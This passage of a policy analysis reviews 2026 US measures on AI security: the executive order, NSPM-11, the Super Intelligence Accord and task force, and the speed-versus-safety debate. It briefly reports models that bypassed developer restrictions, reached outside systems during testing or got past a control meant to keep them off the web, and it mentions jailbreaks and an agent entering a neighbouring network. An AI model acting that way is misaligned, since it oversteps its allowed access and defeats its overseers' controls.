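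Mythos was probably one of several causes. Klare also points to cases of models bypassing their developers' restrictions, and to the quarrel with Anthropic. He quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, telling the New York Times in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". Steinhauser had an interest in saying so, but his remark suggests that the shift began before the spring. Mythos seems to have turned growing unease into a specific task that existing cyber agencies knew how to do.

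### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Under a draft of Trump's AI order that Politico published on 22 May, the government would have asked developers for 90 days with their most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing it after complaints from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

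The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process that works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's ability to attack computer systems against classified benchmarks, which are secret standard tests. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber security agency, CISA.
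3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though they are often described as coming before public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week instead.

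The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model, even if it gave expert help with a pathogen or tended to ignore its operators' instructions. NSM-25 had asked for tests on all three. PPC Land calls the new order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the safety review Trump had abolished. The comparison is fair in that both were meant to give the government an early look at models, but the new review is narrower and developers can skip it.

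Commerce officials help design the process through the director of NIST, but the order does not list them among those the NSA must consult when it decides on a model. The NSA has skilled hackers and knows what foreign ones can do, so it is a reasonable judge of whether a model would help hackers. But it also attacks foreign networks itself, and may want to keep some of the flaws a new model finds for its own use. Outsiders can't check its decisions because the benchmarks and the threshold are secret.

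The voluntary framework is confidential too. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them, but the case for keeping the access rules secret seems weaker.

Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models shall "be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement. Defense One reported this as a ban on agencies imposing licensing, but the wording only prevents them from using the section as authority for it. Congress could still pass a licensing requirement.

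Most of the remaining provisions concern defence against cyber attacks. The Treasury had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Once models can find software flaws in large numbers, several companies may report the same flaw while nobody deals with a worse one, and software maintainers may get more reports than they can handle. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms that they are real, and decides which repairs should come first. Taking part is voluntary, so the clearinghouse can't order a company to install a patch. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and Trump told it to do so within the same 30 days. He also asked it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools.

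This work needs skilled people, and the order told the government's personnel office to widen cyber hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025. Defense One found that the programme had brought in only 10 employees by late May.

The final substantive section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This helps when a criminal is behind an agent, but offers little when an agent breaks in while doing an ordinary job, because the laws the section lists punish people who meant to do something wrong.

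### NSPM-11

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which concerns the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to what it calls the national security enterprise: the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems. It divides its policy into four pillars.

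Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means preferring commercial and open-source AI from several suppliers, and building systems inside the government where those are inadequate. Assurance means that the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also means that no company or adversary can switch off, weaken or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful, including under the law on surveillance and free speech.

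The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is close to the reverse of loss of control, and it gives agencies something they can write into a contract. But the definition doesn't mention speed. An agency that finds a fault in a weekly log and fixes it the next day has arguably monitored and corrected the system, even if an AI agent did its damage in the first ten minutes.

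The definition of "AI incident response" leaves a larger gap. It covers "performance degradation or data loss or spillage" caused by malfunctions or attacks. An agent that gets into a neighbouring network to finish its task faster has not lost data, and its performance may look excellent. A broad reading of "technical malfunctions" might include this case, but the definition does not require that reading.

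The rule against outside interference is plainly a response to the dispute with Anthropic, but it also affects safety. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model can normally withdraw or change the model at once, but it now needs the government's approval first if the armed forces depend on the system. The government has therefore taken on more of the work of noticing such faults and acting on them.

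To enforce the policy, Trump told the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with it. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

Within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, officials had to produce:

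- an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, with a review every year
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems
- a classified annex on sensitive issues
- a plan for secure computing centres, including a range for testing AI

The 120-day tasks, due by 3 October, included faster purchasing from several suppliers, a reserve of outside AI experts, a training curriculum, shared methods for testing AI, and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Agencies also had to offer to help companies protect their models from theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Because some of the results are secret or go only to White House officials, the public can't easily tell how much the agencies finished on time.

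NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, the Biden memorandum, and its associated guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. In May, before the directive was signed, the Pentagon had announced agreements to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks.

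Commentators disagreed about the policy's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive turn from careful governance to fast adoption, while Klare sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". They differ because they compare NSPM-11 with different documents. It puts more weight on speed than Biden's memorandum did, but contains more about testing and control than Trump's own 2025 orders. Civil-liberties groups objected that it removed guardrails, as in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

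### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Neither June directive specified how AI companies should control the models they were building. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order he signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. In official American documents, "super intelligence" therefore now means any AI, not just the AI far beyond human ability that the Canadian workshop discussed.

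*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out four layers of checks. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. These controls should also stop the model from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

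The accord goes further than the June order by covering biological risks and a model's own behaviour as well as hacking, but it creates no legal duty. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

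Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already did several of the things they promised. Existing guardrails had also failed, as when an OpenAI model got past the internal mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the web. An auditor might catch a weak control like that. How much it catches will depend on what it is allowed to see and publish, which the accord leaves the companies to decide.

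On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI. Trump calls the task force the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, so the two names refer to one body, though some coverage suggests there are two. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

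Trump gave the new AI task force two jobs: to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, and to protect Americans' interests. These can conflict, for example if a test result is a reason to delay a model that a Chinese company is about to match. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that industry self-regulation can work, but that safety, security and public trust also require government involvement.

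The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. As Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports, the panel will evaluate the risks in three areas:

- cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure
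- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- "model control and accountability"

Seven months earlier, the intelligence agencies had given the third item, loss of control, two sentences in their annual assessment. Now a task force under the head of those agencies gave it the same prominence as cyber attacks and biological weapons, though it had asked scientists rather than intelligence analysts to write the report.

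The force also told AI companies to notify the government when their models cause incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Prompt notice would let officials warn the owners of other systems. But no law backs the request, so the force's best way to pressure a company that doesn't report incidents is probably through federal contracts, which would work only if the company wants them.

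On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House published dates for the accord's promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

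The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but meeting them shows little about quality. A company could satisfy the commitment by hiring an auditor on 30 December, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit and each company writes its own minimum standards.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States also announced a regular dialogue on AI with China, its main rival, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race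 has a new front* (2026).

Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained this, and it is hard to hold anyone to a spoken promise. The incident channel may prove more useful. A government that sees a foreign AI agent in its networks has to decide quickly whether this is an attack or an accident, and it could at least use the channel to ask.

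### What the measures copy

Some of these measures follow counterterrorism. After 2001 the government put coordinators above agencies that kept their own budgets and chiefs. The Super Intelligence Force has much the same design, and is even led by an official whose post Congress created in response to the September 11 attacks. Two other measures resemble counterterrorism because they need an adversary to target. One is the instruction to prosecute people who hack with AI, and the other is NSPM-11's instruction that the Director of National Intelligence prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI.

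Fewer measures follow biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The designation "covered frontier model" resembles the American label "select agent", which applies to pathogens and toxins that the government considers dangerous enough for special handling. Giving hospitals and banks early access to a model so that they can repair their systems is a little like vaccinating people before an outbreak. The repairs protect them whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Incident notices resemble the reports that doctors must make of certain diseases.

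Despite the resemblance, an AI developer can decline the whole process, whereas a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register with the government and have its staff vetted. Raj Panjabi thinks the voluntary approach is too little. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers that would set off government action before a crisis. None of the 2026 measures contains such a trigger, so no test result or incident obliges anybody to stop a model's release.

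The largest group of measures draws on fields other than counterterrorism and pandemic preparedness. The clearinghouse extends the software industry's practice of reporting and patching flaws, and the channel to Beijing is closer to the hotlines of nuclear arms control. The accord's four layers resemble the internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditor and board committee that check the accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange. Clayton knows that system well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, from 2017 to 2020. But listed companies must by law publish audited accounts, and their executives can go to prison for certifying false ones.

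NSPM-11 is mostly procurement policy, and its main purpose is to protect the government as a customer. Its penalty, the loss of federal contracts, is the heaviest in any of these measures.

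## The case for putting speed and advantage first

Many defence officials think the most serious risk from AI is that a rival will field better systems first. They consider delay dangerous because, while one armed force spends a year making a system safe, its enemy may spend that year learning to fight with an imperfect one.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the political version of the argument. In its introduction, President Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever had the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and compared the contest to the space race.

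The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, applied the argument to the armed forces in a strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend.

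He required the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were already at war. He gave seven showcase projects six months to get something to users. One of them develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

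The navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy in summer 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy's main measure is the time between collecting new data and acting on it. The navy's planners argue that the side that learns fastest will dominate in a long war.

Hegseth's wording is unusually blunt, but the refusal to slow down predates him. In May 2023 John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, acknowledged that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months" and answered "No" (Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also called for new capabilities and new military doctrine, though he gave equal emphasis to managing AI's risks (Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan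 on AI and National Security*). When calls for a slowdown returned in September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The argument has four premises:

1. AI will decide which armed forces have the advantage.
2. Rivals will press ahead whatever the United States does.
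3. Safeguards take time.
4. A country cannot recover the time it loses.

If all four are true, every month the Pentagon spends on safeguards gives its rivals a lasting advantage, so a safeguard would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify a month's delay.

### Why terrorism and pandemics seem poor guides

AI differs from terrorism and pandemics because a country that holds back might lose ground to a rival. The abilities a government might want to hold back are also tied to economic growth, medicine and weapons, and a rival might get all of these first. A terrorist group can kill people and frighten governments, but neither it nor a virus competes with America for economic or military power, and there is no large prize for moving first against either. If Washington takes an extra year to write good rules for laboratories that handle anthrax, no rival uses that year to overtake it.

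Supporters of speed therefore look to contests between states. Besides the space race, they can point to the early Cold War. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security figures, suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest precedent. Both comparisons have weaknesses. The moon landing gave the space race something like a finishing line, but nobody has said what would count as winning at AI. The Cold War rivals eventually negotiated limits on their weapons because each had come to fear the race as well as the other side.

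People who want American dominance can also take terrorism and biological threats seriously. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, rejects what he calls "safetyism" and "doomerism". But in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) also warns of AI-designed bioweapons, terrorists getting hold of powerful models, and large-scale malfunctions by AI agents. He treats these as problems that a leading country is best placed to handle.

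### How well the premises hold up

The second premise has the best support, at least for military AI. The Decoder reported that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces and found that the forces were testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships and finding targets. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how the Chinese state uses special projects, competitions and contracts to turn civilian AI into military capability. This work would be very unlikely to stop if the Pentagon paused.

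But China does accept some delays. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that Chinese regulators have required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and that one assessment held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Those rules apply to services for the public, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese military would wait for. They do undermine the claim that American companies are racing against competitors with no rules.

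There is good evidence for a weaker form of the first premise, that AI is already useful in war. American forces used Claude through a targeting platform called Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war against Iran (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). A navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

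None of this shows that AI determines who wins. The United States was far stronger than Iran before it had any language models, and a high user count may mostly reflect office work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces assimilate it. He compared a force that cannot to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* complained that American strategy assumes a technological lead will automatically become a military advantage.

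Safeguards do take time, as the third premise holds, but how much time depends heavily on how a government runs them. In Abiri's best example, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the American drug regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews. He also reports that most leading Chinese language models cleared their government's checks within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. He concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. His evidence shows that a government can sometimes speed up a slow safeguard without abolishing it, but it comes mostly from drugs, cars and finance, so it cannot show that testing a frontier model for military use would be quick.

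Some safety work may save time. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, acknowledges that advanced AI is hard to use where lives are at stake because its behaviour is hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling models so that the armed forces can use them more. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programs get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use". If he is right, a commander who has seen good test results may adopt a system sooner.

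The fourth premise is the weakest, at least as a claim about models. On a public website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to figures Abiri cites. Those figures are old and measure users' preferences, but more recent estimates also suggest that the gap is small. The Cipher Brief reported in June 2026 that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to seven months. According to Mahmood, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take three months on average to catch up with the frontier.

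Rivals can also catch up by copying. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models on which those systems are built. But if Chinese companies can close a gap in months, American companies probably could too, and they could then recover from a short delay for testing.

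Supporters of speed can reply that the race that matters is over adoption. Armed forces take years to absorb a technology. Suppose one country gets a model six months before another but needs three years to put it to use, while the other needs two. The second country will be using it six months before the first. Time lost in retraining staff, cleaning up data and rewriting doctrine is much harder to recover than a lost lead on a benchmark. This is the most convincing version of the case, but it also weakens the complaint about safeguards. If adoption takes years, a few weeks of testing is a small part of the delay, and poor data or slow purchasing probably matters more.

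### Unreliable systems can lose battles

An army gains nothing by fielding a bad system quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that hasty adoption can expose weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 said AI could pick military targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

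Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* accuses the department of measuring success by adoption rate instead of reliability. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he made deployment speed central to the monthly reports, and people under pressure to report fast deployment have little reason to look for faults.

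Hegseth answered that early failures speed up learning, and that forces should give tools to operators and improve the tools within days. Good software companies work this way. The approach suits logistics or paperwork, where somebody can spot a mistake and undo it, much better than it suits targeting, because nobody can undo a strike. An enemy may also hold back its best method of fooling a system until war starts, so peacetime use would never reveal the flaw.

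The phrase "imperfect alignment" makes this harder to settle, because Hegseth did not say how much misalignment is tolerable or for which tasks. Taken literally, his sentence is easy to accept, since no developer has a perfectly aligned model and waiting for one would mean never using AI. The continuous testing that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would at least give commanders a current measure of how often a system fails, without holding every new model back for a long review.

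### Racing can leave both sides less safe

Abiri mainly argues that the race defeats its own purpose. Each country drops safeguards because it fears the other, rivals soon obtain the same abilities, and both end up facing dangerous systems that neither has learned to control. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation".

Pruet and colleagues describe a more specific danger, in which one country leads in AI and another is permanently behind. The country behind can attack its rival's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually, the country loses something each year by waiting but never a catastrophic amount, so starting a war makes no sense. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the country might lose everything by waiting, and an attack could look like the smaller loss.

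The case for speed is strongest if a short lead can be decisive, because lost time is then unrecoverable. But that is also when a rival has most reason to strike first. If leads are temporary, the race is less dangerous and a delay does less harm. An American official who insists in public that the winner will take everything may also persuade Beijing that it must not come second.

The usual reply is that a clear lead keeps the peace. Abiri quotes the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a much stronger side does not need to fight to get what it wants, while a weaker one would be foolish to try. Bessent applied the idea to diplomacy when he said that China was willing to have useful talks on AI "because we are in the lead". The argument may have some merit, but it requires a large and lasting lead, and a few months is not enough.

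A better reply is that a race does not end when one side slows down. If America slowed down and China did not, the dangerous systems would still be built, and China would have them first. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but not against an agreement that both sides could check. Mahmood himself wants adversaries to prove, through technical verification, that they are not using AI to threaten Americans. He also believes no major AI company could stop a capable state from stealing its best model. If he is right, better security at the companies would protect the American lead more than a slightly faster release would.

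### Dependence on private suppliers

The Pentagon cannot build frontier models itself, so moving fast means relying on the few companies that can. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, describes AI as a technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). Those companies can change their prices, their terms or the models themselves. Products made for the general public may also be unsuited to war. Estes writes that military AI, unlike office software, has to cope with conditions such as deception, missing data and broken communications.

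As remedies, Hegseth's strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use" and systems to have standard connections, so that the department could swap one company's model for another's. Competition among suppliers is also an American strength, and a state laboratory would probably have moved more slowly. But swapping works only while several companies have models of similar quality, and the dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a disagreement over terms can put a leading model out of favour. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of that company's talent and technology. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These requirements would give the department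 more information about its suppliers but would not reduce its dependence on them.

### How former officials judge the balance

Most former officials who have spoken publicly want fast adoption of AI, but many reject the idea that the Pentagon must give up safety to get it. Nguyen thinks agencies should require both speed and safeguards, and wants Congress to pay for independent testing. Horowitz thinks NSPM-11 keeps more of Biden's policy than it changes, since both make human commanders responsible for how they use AI, but he questions whether this administration will follow its own rules.

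Others are less sure that anyone can strike the balance yet. Pruet and colleagues spoke to 18 people, including former deputy national security advisers and senior staff of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, came closest to Hegseth's position, saying the most important thing was "to get there first". Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, saw "massive uncertainty", with leaders hearing both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

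OpenAI sells models to the Pentagon and chose whom to interview, so these 18 people are not a random sample. But the company had little to gain from reporting that none of them was confident about the best course of action. The practitioners the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed were similarly divided between speed, safety and a balance of the two. Hegseth may be right that delay is the greater risk, but he is much more confident than most of these people were.

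## The case for treating AI as a counterterrorism problem

Hegseth and other supporters of speed worry most about what a rival government will do with AI, but others in and around the national security community worry more about what a dozen people could do with it. A very large attack used to take money, trained specialists and years of work, so usually only a state could attempt one. If AI supplies much of the expertise, a small group could attempt one too. On this view, the government has the same job it took on after 2001, which is to find hostile people, keep dangerous capabilities away from them, and limit the damage when that fails.

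### Mass killing or many small attacks

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are mainly concerned with mass killing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They point out that Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in the Tokyo subway, and argue that a similar cult guided by AI could kill far more. They make the same argument about attacks on power and water systems, which only states and very skilled hackers can now carry out.

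Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that defenders can use AI to keep up with attackers. A new pathogen would spread while scientists were still working on a treatment. Operators of old infrastructure often leave software flaws unfixed for years because the system can't stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed. They therefore suggest spreading a dual-use technology widely if it favours defenders, and restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to AI, because the same model can favour the defenders of a constantly updated web browser and the attackers of a neglected water plant.

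Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that AI will let ever smaller groups carry out targeted violence from a distance. His main example is a cheap drone carrying a free vision model that can tell vehicles apart by size, or people by clothing or skin colour. No army would trust such a crude system to choose targets, but a terrorist group might, because it cares less about hitting the wrong person and often attacks undefended places.

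Fishman thinks attacks of this kind will probably happen within a few years. He also admits that terrorists can be slow to adopt technology. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al Qaeda was ignoring social media, and three years later the group was using it in earnest. He discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, however, predicts only a modest gain in competence among low-level attackers.

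The two arguments imply that governments should watch different models. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the most capable models, which a few companies control, while Fishman worries about models that are good enough, free to download and able to run on simple devices.

### The counterterrorism toolkit, applied to AI

Governments fight terrorism with six main tools: intelligence sharing, identity checks, watchlists, reports of suspicious activity, control of dangerous materials, and protection of likely targets. Each has a counterpart for AI. Some already exist, mostly as voluntary arrangements, and others are proposals.

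Intelligence sharing matters because no single body sees the whole threat. An AI company may notice a user asking for help with a nerve agent, while an intelligence agency may know that the user belongs to a terrorist group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. That includes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared such information. Briefing the government is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer frameworks and protections for companies that do it.

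The government's own channels have taken longer. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre. Owners of water systems, banks and hospitals already share warnings through such centres, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first for a technology instead of a sector. The AI centre was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The White House announced a coordination group in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group sounds like the clearinghouse Trump had ordered in June. In August, an industry alliance announced plans for its own exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

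These channels may be less reliable than their number suggests. A 2015 law removes legal obstacles for companies that share information about cyber threats, but CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) points out that Congress had let it lapse twice in five months by March 2026. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that CISA, the agency infrastructure operators would normally expect to hear from, was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October.

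Most of the channels also deal with cyber attacks. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological threats, where much of what the government knows about attackers is highly classified. Her example of what can happen without shared facts began on 12 June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman compares the affair to a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they played. The government can evidently force a company to withdraw a model in an emergency, even though its routine testing is voluntary.

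Hersman proposes a fusion centre for AI threats, where government and companies would combine what they know. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes making the Director of National Intelligence's office the federal hub.

Banks must verify who their customers are, which makes it harder for terrorists to move money under false names. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to borrow this practice and verify users before giving them access to sensitive abilities. A virologist could get detailed help once she had shown who she was and why she needed it, while someone with a new anonymous account would get a more restricted model. They would also require sellers of advanced chips to get a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer.

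Vetted access already exists for some models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave cyber defenders controlled access to Mythos before other users. But an invitation list is easier to run than a system that any legitimate researcher can apply to.

Many gatekeepers can use the same watchlist to decide whom to stop. The AI counterpart is a list of banned accounts. A company can close an abusive user's account, but he may open another under a new name or move to a competitor. Identity checks make false names harder to use. To stop him moving to a competitor, companies have to warn each other, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers information about potential attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that the government and companies share information about employees whom AI developers fired for being serious security risks. People put on such a list by mistake would have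 good reason to object, as sceptics of the threat emphasise.

Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Fishman writes that leading AI companies already have skilled teams that track abuse, and he wants companies that host open-weight models to build similar ones. A developer can pass what it finds to the government, and the Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report incidents. The public could help too. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes "SeeSay4AI", a version of the post-2001 campaign that asked Americans to report anything suspicious. Jackson concedes that the earlier campaign's tips were of limited accuracy and value. A bigger gap is that no company can see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

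The non-proliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* centers on controlling materials. Hendrycks and colleagues think large states will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They don't expect this to work on terrorists, who are less predictable, so they want to limit what terrorists can get. The plan covers chips, model weights and the use of models through companies' products.

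*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Officials would record where each chip went and inspect data centres to check that it was still there. Chips could also estimate their location from the time that signals take to reach them from known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country. A smuggled chip could then shut itself down. The United States already had some export controls on chips when the paper was written, so this part of the plan would mostly tighten an existing system. The paper presents the location features as a way to reduce smuggling and does not claim that they would end it.

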